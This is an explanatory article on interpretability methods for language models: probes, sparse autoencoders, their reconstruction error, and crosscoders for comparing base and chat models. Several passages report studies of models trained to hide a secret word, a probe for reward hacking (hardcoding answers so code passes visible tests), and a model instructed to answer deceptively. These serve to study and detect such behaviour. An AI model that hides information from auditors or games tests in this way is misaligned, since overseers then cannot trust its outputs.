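A probe's results also depend on which token it uses. Smith and colleagues got their best results by taking the highest value over the whole prompt. Using the marker that ends the user's turn worked almost as well, and they suggest that the model gathers information about harmful content there. A probe on another token might have missed this information.

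The concept may also have a form that a linear probe can't detect, like the moderate temperature in the example. How much this matters depends on how the probe is scored. When a network stores two rare features in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, a linear estimate of either feature recovers only half its variance. But a classifier can detect whether $f_1$ is present by checking if $h$ is above 0.5, and it will be wrong only when both features are active.

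A more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, can detect concepts that a linear one misses. But its success is weaker evidence that the language model represents the concept, because the classifier may compute it from simpler information that the model never combined. For instance, a classifier that receives two numbers could learn to add them even if the language model had not.

Finally, the dataset may be too small. If a probe gets 60% of 50 balanced test examples right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the result could be due to chance. Kazei had to leave out sports questions because the model answered none of the 26 correctly, which left no positive examples for a probe of correctness. Training a second probe at the same site, with the same number of examples, for a similar concept that the model is known to represent can show whether the test is sensitive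 enough. If that probe also fails, the test was too weak to support any conclusion.

### What behaviour can show

A model's behaviour can sometimes prove that a distinction is present in its activations. If a model always outputs its most likely next token, the first token of its answer depends only on the last-layer activation at the end of the prompt. Qwen starts its refusals differently from its other answers, so this activation must differ between the two. Kazei uses this argument to explain why a refusal probe should succeed on that activation. The argument requires no SAE or probe, but it covers only last-layer differences that appear in the output.

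The argument doesn't extend to the reasons for the behaviour. Whether an answer is correct depends on how it relates to the world, and as Kazei notes, the model need not represent that relation.

A model's mention of a concept is stronger evidence that it has the concept than its silence is that it doesn't. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy had a secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf", and had to avoid saying it. Some copies gave hints, while others refused to discuss the word. They rarely leaked it in response to ordinary requests for a hint, and never in response to unrelated questions. But a linear probe identified each copy's secret word from its activations with almost perfect accuracy.

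### A reader that learned not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva's main subject was a tool called an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. They gave such oracles activations from the copies with secret words and asked what the word was. One might expect an oracle to do best on the kind of activations it was trained on, but the opposite happened. For copies that gave hints and had trained only on the game, the results were:

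| What the oracle had trained on | Named the exact word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy became poor at reporting "leaf" but could still report "moon". When one copy had both secret words, each oracle tended not to report the word it had trained with. A probe on the oracle's own late layers still identified that word far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of its ability to name the word, so the failure arose between the oracle's internal representation and its answer.

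An auditor who had only the third oracle might have concluded that the model had no secret. This is the same error as assuming that a model lacks a concept because the concept is missing from a dictionary. The cause is different, since these oracles had apparently learned to ignore something that was present throughout their training. In both cases, a second tool with a different training history can reveal what the first one missed.

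The probes scored almost perfectly, but activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise the copy instead of its word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this possibility, and the probes' success on unrelated prompts makes it more likely. Each word had four copies, so a stricter test would train the probe on three and test it on the fourth. The first oracle's results are better evidence that the activations contain the word itself, because it named the exact word without having trained on any of these copies.

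### A gap that may belong to the model

In Kazei's study, by contrast, the model itself may lack the concept. Qwen answered 235 of the 784 questions correctly, refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations because the model gave them fluently and with no sign of doubt. Kazei then searched the 32,768 latents of a public SAE for any that marked refusals or confabulations.

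Several latents marked refusals, including ones for the opening words, apologies, official language and polite language. No comparable latents marked the confabulations. The latents that fired more on confabulations responded to the topic, phrasing or format of the answer.

A probe distinguished refusals from confabulations with accuracy 7.4 percentage points above that of the best text classifier. This doesn't prove that the SAE missed a confabulation feature, because the probe could succeed by detecting refusals alone and treating everything else as a confabulation. Testing whether the model represents confabulation itself requires comparing wrong answers with correct ones. On that comparison, the probe's advantage over the text classifiers was only 2.4 points, and on obscure questions about older events it did 2.5 points worse than they did.

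Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and confabulates when it lacks the fact, so confabulation is probably not a separate state. Earlier work on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku described the reverse, in which the models refuse by default and recognising a name switches the refusal off.

The evidence that the model itself lacks the concept is suggestive but incomplete. The SAE was trained on the base version of Qwen, which had no chat training, and it explained only half the variance of these activations. Kazei therefore warns that a missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks the signal. The probe results are stronger evidence, but they come from linear probes on the last token of the question. Across all the questions, the probes also had a small advantage over the text classifiers, which held up when Kazei repeated the test on random subsamples.

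The answer also differs between models. On questions from PopQA, a public set of factual questions, a probe for correct answers beat the text classifiers by 4.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 24.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the probe's advantage in Llama remained when Kazei excluded refusals. If an SAE for Llama also had no latent connected with wrong answers, it would be more likely that the SAE had missed the concept than that Llama lacked it.

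### Concepts that nobody can label

Every probe starts from a concept that someone has thought of. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that SAEs have a mixed record because some of the tasks they were tested on also start from a known concept, while others don't. SAEs lost to simpler methods when the researcher supplied the concept, as in detecting basketball players' names or making a model more sycophantic. They did well when the researcher was looking for unknown concepts, such as those that predict how many people click on a headline or those a model represents while it adds two numbers.

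Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance, even if it is familiar once found. For instance, a researcher may understand surprise but not have guessed that it predicts clicks. They also argue that SAEs should do worse than probes on known concepts, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activation, while a probe can use the whole activation.

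Smith and colleagues made a small discovery of this kind. Using SAE probes, they found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they corrected this before the main tests. They think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find flaws in datasets as successfully as SAEs had, which weakens the claim that such discoveries need an SAE.

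If Peng and colleagues are right, SAEs are most useful where nobody can check what they have missed. A probe can show that the dictionary lacks a known concept, but an unknown concept has no labels with which to train a probe, so researchers have no way to notice that it is missing. They can test a discovery made with an SAE by labeling new examples, but they cannot test a failure to discover anything in the same way.

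Knowing which concept to look for isn't always enough to train a probe either, because people may be unable to collect examples that isolate it. Marks assigns only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and sees more value in these cases. For example, a model might tell people what it believes is correct, or what it expects them to believe is correct. When the two agree, the answers are the same, so a probe trained on those answers can't learn the difference. The DeepMind researcher in the exchange doubted that this would come up often, since anyone willing to put great effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing examples.

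## Looking for the concept in the reconstruction error

Probes can't find concepts that nobody has labelled, but researchers can also look for missing concepts in the SAE's reconstruction error. Every activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and this error, $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$, so whatever the SAE dropped from the activation must be in $\mathbf{e}$. Researchers can calculate how much of a probe's signal is in $\mathbf{e}$ if the concept has labels, and can at least estimate how much the dictionary is missing if it doesn't.

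### Dividing a probe's score

A linear probe scores an activation by its dot product with a direction $\mathbf{w}$, and this score divides in the same way as the activation:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e} .$$

The concept's signal is the difference between the average score on texts that have the concept and the average on texts that don't. With $\Delta$ for that difference,

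$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \Delta\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \Delta a_i \, (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w} \cdot \Delta\mathbf{e} .$$

Each term in the sum is one latent's contribution, and the decoder's constant offset cancels out.

Suppose that a probe for "is about Camden" scores 2.0 higher on texts about Camden than on other texts, and that neither of two SAEs has a Camden latent. With invented numbers, the signal might divide as follows:

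| Source of the signal | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| "Street markets" latent | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "North London" latent | none | 0.8 |
| "Live music" latent | none | 0.4 |
| "Canals" latent | none | 0.3 |
| Total in the reconstruction | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Reconstruction error | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The first SAE has lost 85% of the signal, but it could still have an excellent reconstruction score. If $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1 and the activation has length 10, an error of 1.7 along $\mathbf{w}$ has a squared length of 2.89, which is less than 3% of the activation's squared length. The second SAE has kept 90% of the signal in four broader latents, so a researcher could detect the concept by combining them.

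Dividing a probe's signal between the reconstruction and the error tests only one fixed direction, so it can overstate a loss. If an SAE returned every activation at half its length, half of every probe's signal would be in the error. But a new probe trained on the reconstruction would do as well as the original. A probe trained on the error would also succeed for every concept, even though the SAE had lost none of them. A concept has really been omitted if a new probe does worse on the reconstruction than on the raw activation.

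Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a named concept that was mostly in the reconstruction error. They used an existing probe for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding the answers but fails the hidden ones. Of the probe's margin of 3.84, 1.00 came from a public SAE's reconstruction and 2.84 (74%) came from the error.

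Tiwari and colleagues also removed the contributions of the latents most closely aligned with the probe. This flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the raw activation. Removing a second set of 50 latents, chosen by how much each added to the probe's score in practice, gave a similar result (32.7% against 2.1%). Someone who studied only the latents could have given a convincing account of the probe that left out most of its signal. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that researchers should check how much of a signal the reconstruction preserves before they interpret the latents.

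Their main experiment was closer to the second SAE in the example. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and used a probe for whether a statement is true. Removing the probe's direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 of the SAE's 16,384 latents changed 12.1%, compared with less than 1% for random latents. These 16 were among the latents most aligned with the probe and among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing the 16 most aligned latents changed only 6.8%, because a latent can point in the right direction but rarely fire. So the dictionary contained much of what the model used, but searching by direction alone would have missed a good part of it.

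These outcomes can have the same overall reconstruction score. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with two activations that lie along different axes. One SAE reconstructs the first activation with an error of 0.5 and the second exactly, and another does the reverse. The two SAEs have the same squared error and the same number of active latents, but each distorts a reading that the other preserves.

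Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term that penalizes distorting linear readings. Averaged over all possible readings, distortion fell by about 11% with no increase in reconstruction error, although some individual readings got worse. In a comparison on one Pythia model, the new SAE was no better for probes that use only a few latents, so preserving information in the reconstruction is a different goal from giving each concept a latent.

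### Estimating how much is missing

Researchers often call what an SAE fails to explain "dark matter". Shi and colleagues warn that the term covers at least three measurements that aren't interchangeable. The first, the share of activation variance left in the error, is the only one that measures the reconstruction error itself. The second is the share of influence that passes through unexplained parts of a diagram of the model's computation, and the third is the share of prompts for which researchers found their own explanation unsatisfying.

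Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to work out what this error consists of. In their model, it has three sources:

$$\mathbf{e} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \text{ not learned}} c_i \, \mathbf{f}_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{e}_{\text{dense}}}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{e}_{\text{intro}}}_{\text{introduced error}} .$$

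The first term contains the features that have no latent, each with direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ and strength $c_i$. The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sum of a few directions, such as noise. Introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned, for example when a latent fires at the wrong strength. Only the first term contains the missing concepts that a wider dictionary of the same kind could add.

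To separate these sources without knowing the features, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the error from the activation. If $\mathbf{B}$ is the best matrix for this, they define

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}} = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{e}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \mathbf{e} - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} ,$$

leaving out a constant that the regression also fits. Suppose that the dictionary lacks a single feature $\mathbf{f}$, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, and that the SAE makes no other mistakes. The error is then $(\mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{f}$, a linear function of the activation, so the regression predicts it perfectly. Introduced error depends on which latents cross their thresholds, so a linear regression should mostly fail to predict it.

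The researchers tested public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error vector, depending on the SAE. This share fell as the dictionary got wider and as more latents were active, which is consistent with the predictable part containing features that have no latent yet. Part of the error is shrinkage, since the reconstructions in the Gemma Scope collection were about 10% shorter than the activations. But shrinkage alone doesn't explain the predicted error, because it would make that error point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between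 them was only about 0.5.

These percentages are averages over the coordinates of the vector, and Shi and colleagues point out that such an average can differ from the share of total variance explained. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 99 and the regression explains 10% of it, while another has a variance of 1 and the regression explains 90% of it. The average is 50%, but the regression explains only about 11% of the total variance.

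Engels and colleagues then measured what remains unexplained when the linear prediction is added to the SAE's reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\left(\mathbf{x},\ \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}\right) .$$

At the middle layers the researchers studied most closely, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) due to the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened at a fixed L0. The total error shrank, so the improvement came from the linear part. The researchers infer that the new features a wider SAE learns had been in the linear part of the narrower SAE's error.

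### An extrapolation to infinite width

To estimate the share due to absent features, one also needs to know how much error would remain if the dictionary had a latent for every feature. No such dictionary exists, so Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the existing SAEs and extended it. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

$$\text{FVU}(F) = 0.186 + 2.708\, F^{-0.317} ,$$

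where $F$ is the number of latents. The second term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, and Engels and colleagues attribute it to absent features. The constant is what they expect to remain at any width. The formula gives these values:

| Latents | Variance unexplained | Due to absent features | Expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 18.6% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 6.5% | 18.6% |
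| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 18.6% |

By this estimate, absent features account for about 40% of the error in the narrowest of these SAEs and about 15% in the widest. Most of the widest SAE's error would then come from dense structure or inaccuracies introduced by the SAE, and adding more latents of the same kind would not fix either.

The estimate depends heavily on the constant. If the true limit were 15% instead of 18.6%, absent features would account for about 7% of the variance in the widest SAE, twice the figure in the table. A long tail of rare features could lower the error so slowly that it would seem to level off at a constant over the widths tested. At four other layers, the nonlinear error also seemed to fall somewhat as dictionaries widened, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. If it does fall there, some absent features must be in the nonlinear part, and the division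 isn't as clean as the method assumes.

Two checks on artificial data gave different results. In the first, Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, so they knew every feature. They hid some latents to imitate absent features and added noise to imitate the other two sources of error. The method's estimates correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for introduced error.

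In the second check, the researchers used sums of random directions, with about 100 of 100,000 features active in 4,000 dimensions. They added no noise, so all of the error came from missing features, but the regression still failed to predict part of it. This is probably because the features overlapped, which makes a linear map pick up interference from the features that the SAE did learn. The researchers suggest that random vectors are a poor imitation of real activations. But the successful check used only directions that an SAE had already learned, and the missing features may be arranged differently.

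The medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained provide independent support. On clinical text, they left a smaller error than the general Gemma Scope SAEs did, and a linear regression predicted less of that error. Both results are expected if the predictable part of the general SAEs' error consisted largely of medical features that the medical SAEs had learned.

### What the two parts contain

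If the linear part of the error holds more unlearned features than the nonlinear part, a second SAE should learn it more easily. Engels and colleagues tested this on a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. They trained one new SAE on each part, using about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automatic test of interpretability.

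Both differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE that explains 41% of the nonlinear error has found a good deal of structure in it. That structure doesn't have to come from missing concepts, because an SAE can also make systematic mistakes on features it already has. For example, if a latent for French text always fires too strongly in poetry, the error will contain the French direction whenever the text is a French poem.

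The length of the error can also indicate whether it contains missing features. Suppose the missing features are perpendicular and each has a fixed strength $s_i$ when active. The squared length of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active ones, which equals the activation's dot product with $\sum_i s_i \mathbf{f}_i$. So if the error consists of separate features, a linear probe on the activation should predict the error's squared length. Such probes explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared length. After the first few layers, they did much better than predictions from the token, the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's loss. The length of the nonlinear part was harder to predict than that of the linear part, which again suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

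The linear and nonlinear parts of the error both affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activations with the reconstruction plus one part of the error and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy came back. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more. But putting the nonlinear part back could help simply by cancelling the SAE's mistakes, so its effect on predictions isn't evidence that it contains missing concepts.

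The encoder seems to cause little of the nonlinear error. When the researchers kept the decoder and searched for better latent values on each token, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5% and the nonlinear part hardly changed. They also found that wider SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error on the same tokens as narrower ones.

These results measure how much an SAE leaves out in total and don't identify any concept. The 12.5% attributed to absent features could consist of a few strong features or many weak ones. A large error also doesn't imply that the SAE is the reason a particular latent is missing, since the concept might not be in the activation at all. And a dictionary can reconstruct the activation well even though no single latent fits the concept, as when it has absorbed "starts with S" into its "short" latent or spread a curved feature over many latents. The error then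 contains little of what the researcher is looking for.

### Are the errors unusually damaging?

If SAE errors disturbed a model much more than other changes of the same size, it would suggest SAEs systematically drop something important. Early experiments on GPT-2 seemed to show this. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities far more than replacing it with a random point equally far from the original.

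Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reply that the random points were a poor comparison. Random directions are equally likely to point any way, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They therefore generated pairs of random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation along the difference between the two members of a pair. An earlier attempt at a realistic comparison had moved the original activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original and so does extra damage.

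With the new comparison, on about 2 million tokens, SAE errors no longer looked unusual. At layer 6, they changed the model's probabilities by nearly the same amount on average as the perturbations they were compared with. The match varied at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) adds some support from a different experiment. It gradually moved activations towards either a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, and the model's output changed most sharply at almost the same point in both cases.

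The reply weakens the case that SAEs drop especially important information, but it doesn't show that the errors are harmless. Lee and Heimersheim got similar results when they moved activations along the difference between two real activations. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is a mixture of features, so an SAE error disturbs GPT-2 about as much as a random mixture of GPT-2's features would.

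Errors can be essential to a particular task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examined how Gemma 2 2B matches a verb to its subject when a relative clause separates them. The researchers used SAE latents and error terms to build a circuit, which is a simplified diagram of the parts that produce the answer. Removing the error terms from the residual stream destroyed performance. The errors might have contained information about the subject's number, but removing everything the SAEs failed to reconstruct could also have disrupted the model in other ways.

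*ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions led to better next-token predictions than the original activations. The researchers split the SAE's reconstruction error into a part aligned with the directions that matter for the current prediction and a part perpendicular to them. Adding the aligned part back lowered the model's loss by 0.11, so the SAE had lost some useful information, but adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33. Some of what an SAE discards may therefore be irrelevant to the next token, though the model could still need it later in the text.

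### From the error to a named concept

A researcher can test whether the error contains a particular concept by training a second SAE on the error from text in which the concept is common. Koriagin and colleagues did this for whole subjects, such as chemistry. They left the constant offset out of the second SAE's decoder, so the second SAE adds nothing to the reconstruction unless one of its latents is active.

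If a second SAE trained on the first SAE's reconstruction error learns a latent for the concept, the activation contains that information, but the first SAE may have captured it too. For example, if the first SAE has a Camden latent that always fires at 90% of the correct strength, the remaining 10% goes into the error every time the text is about Camden, and the second SAE could learn its own Camden latent from it. To rule this out, the researcher can check whether a probe on the first SAE's reconstruction already detects the concept.

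Kazei found no latents that clearly marked Qwen's confabulations, but the SAE in that study left half the variance in the error. The same checks could clarify this result. If a new probe for correct and wrong answers kept the original probe's small advantage over text classifiers on the reconstruction, the SAE would have preserved whatever the original probe detected, and the latent would be missing because of how the dictionary divides up that information. If the advantage disappeared on the reconstruction but remained on the error, the SAE would have dropped the information. However, the advantage is so small that the study may have too few questions to distinguish these outcomes.

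## Concepts that appear in one model's dictionary and not in another's

When a dictionary seems to lack a concept, researchers usually don't know what the missing latent would look like. Comparing two related models makes this easier, because one model can supply the latent that the other seems to lack. Researchers typically compare a base model with a chat model made by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on more specialised examples. If a latent for "the user has stated something false" appears only in the chat model's dictionary, fine-tuning may have created the concept, or the base model may already have had it and its dictionary missed it.

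### How a crosscoder compares two models

Training a separate SAE on each model would make the comparison unreliable, since two SAEs can differ even when they come from the same model. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead learns one dictionary for both models. The models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations at the same layer and token into a single value for each latent:

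$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right) .$$

The decoder has a separate direction for each model, so the same values produce two reconstructions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j a_j \, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j a_j \, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} .$$

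The original design uses a penalty on total activity, known as an L1 penalty, which counts the lengths of both directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j a_j \left( \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right) .$$

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction is useless, and the penalty shrinks that direction to nothing. Researchers therefore took a base direction with almost no length as a sign that the base model lacked the concept. They measured this with the relative norm difference,

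$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2} \left( 1 + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)} \right) ,$$

which is 1 when the base direction has no length and 0.5 when the two directions are equally long.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They called a latent "chat-only" if $\Delta_j$ was at least 0.9, which means that its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Of the 73,728 latents, 3,176 were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only by the mirror-image rule, and 53,569 had directions of similar length. The three groups were clearly separate, but this does not show that the base model lacks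 the chat-only concepts. A missing concept should produce a short base direction, but other causes can produce one too.

### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model.

In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty removes it there altogether. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If a latent contributes an amount $c$ to the base reconstruction, the squared error and the penalty add up to

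$$(0.3 - c)^2 + \lambda c .$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, this is lowest at $c = 0$. The same calculation for the chat model gives a contribution of 0.7. The crosscoder therefore gives the latent no base direction, although the base model represents the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength. The base model's share of the concept ends up in its reconstruction error.

Latent decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. If its strength is 1 in each, a shared latent with one direction of length 1 for each model adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together add $\lambda$ each and reconstruct both activations just as well. The total loss is the same, so training does not favor the shared latent, and the concept can appear in the dictionary as two exclusive latents.

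The penalty can even favour the misleading version if the models use a concept in partly different contexts. For example, both models might represent apology when reading a letter of apology, but only the chat model might do so before declining a request, and only the base model in some forum posts. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one shared and two exclusive. The L1 crosscoder gets the same loss with two, one for all the chat model's uses and one for all the base model's, which leaves a latent free to represent something else.

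Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in their crosscoder, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly fired on different texts. In the rest, they overlapped more, as one would expect if the crosscoder had split a shared concept in two.

### Latent scaling

To test a supposedly exclusive latent, Minder and colleagues take its values and its chat direction and ask how well they explain the base model. For a target vector $\mathbf{y}_n$ on each token $n$, they find the scale $\beta$ that minimises

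$$\sum_n \left\lVert \beta \, a_{j,n} \, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_n \right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $a_{j,n}$ is the latent's value on that token. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_n a_{j,n} \left( \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{y}_n \right)}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_n a_{j,n}^2} .$$

They use two targets. The first is what remains of the activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution, which includes anything the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. The second is the reconstruction. They compute both scales for each model and take the ratios:

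$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}} .$$

The first is the error ratio and the second is the reconstruction ratio. Dividing by the chat model's value helps because features overlap, so even a concept that the base model lacks can have a small positive scale there. For the examples above, the ratios would be:

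| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage, with strength 0.3 in the base model | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, with both latents always firing together | 0 | 1 |
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |

Two ratios help distinguish a concept the base model lacks from one its dictionary missed. The error ratio shows whether the dictionary dropped the concept, and the reconstruction ratio shows whether other latents represent it. If both are near zero, there is some evidence that the base model lacks the concept. Researchers can run this test because the chat model gives them a direction to look for and a list of tokens on which to look. For a London borough with no latent in any dictionary, they have neither unless they collect labelled examples.

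A ratio between 0 and 1 is harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues show that in a simple case, where the concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, $\beta$ equals that strength times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. So a reconstruction ratio of 0.5 could mean that the base model has the concept at half strength on all of those tokens, or at full strength on half of them.

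### How many exclusive latents failed the test

Minder and colleagues ran the test on five pairs of models. They counted a latent as falsely exclusive if its ratio was above 0.6. They also trained BatchTopK crosscoders, which have no penalty on the lengths of the directions.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | L1: failed | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
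| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

For Gemma, then, about two-thirds of the concepts that fine-tuning seemed to create were already in the base model in some form. The threshold of 0.6 is lenient, since the complete-shrinkage example above, with an error ratio of 0.3, would pass. Error ratios in the Gemma crosscoder reached only about 0.5, so decoupling probably caused most of the failures there. When both ratios had to be below 0.2, only 13 latents passed in the L1 crosscoder, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK one.

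BatchTopK is less prone to decoupling because it limits how many latents can be active. On a text where both models have the concept, a shared latent uses one of the available places, while a pair of exclusive latents uses two. BatchTopK also has no penalty on the length of a direction, so nothing in the training objective pushes it to erase a weak but useful base direction.

The 301 latents that passed are more than twice the 134 labelled chat-only in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so the norm rule can also overlook concepts that are largely specific to the chat model. BatchTopK favours shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents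 but also more decoupling, and the number that passed their test did not increase.

They repeated the test on an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same layer of the same two models. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only. For 17.7% of these, the reconstruction ratio fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, much as in the first L1 crosscoder. The error ratios were higher than before, which suggests more complete shrinkage. Some chat-only latents still looked clearly distinct. This crosscoder's training text left out Gemma's chat format. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on that format's markers, so their absence from the training text may partly explain why this crosscoder found so few chat-only latents.

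The latents that pass also matter more to the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added selected latents' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the predictions near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by latent scaling picked out the useful latents, but ranking by $\Delta_j$ did not.

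Even the better crosscoder misses much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full responses, its reconstruction error for the chat model closed slightly more of that gap than all its latents together. Fine-tuning could therefore have produced a behaviour even if no latent exclusive to the chat model represents it.

### When the concept has moved to another direction

Latent scaling tests for the concept along the chat model's direction. If fine-tuning moved the concept to a perpendicular direction, both ratios could be near zero even though the base model has the concept. A linear probe trained on the base model's activations to predict when the latent fires could detect this case, because it doesn't assume any direction.

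The problem is unavoidable when the two models were trained separately, because their activation spaces need not line up at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare such models and train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They use this map to translate a latent's direction into the other model's activation space, steer each model along its own version of the direction, and have a language model rate how similar the resulting behaviour is. If the behaviour is equally visible in both, the concept was not exclusive to one model.

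They applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Many of the latents that a standard crosscoder marked as most exclusive got the lowest possible exclusivity score, because their effects carried over almost perfectly to the other model. Their own design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, did better. It reserves some latents for each model and forces their direction in the other model to be exactly zero. Its exclusive latents included one for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen.

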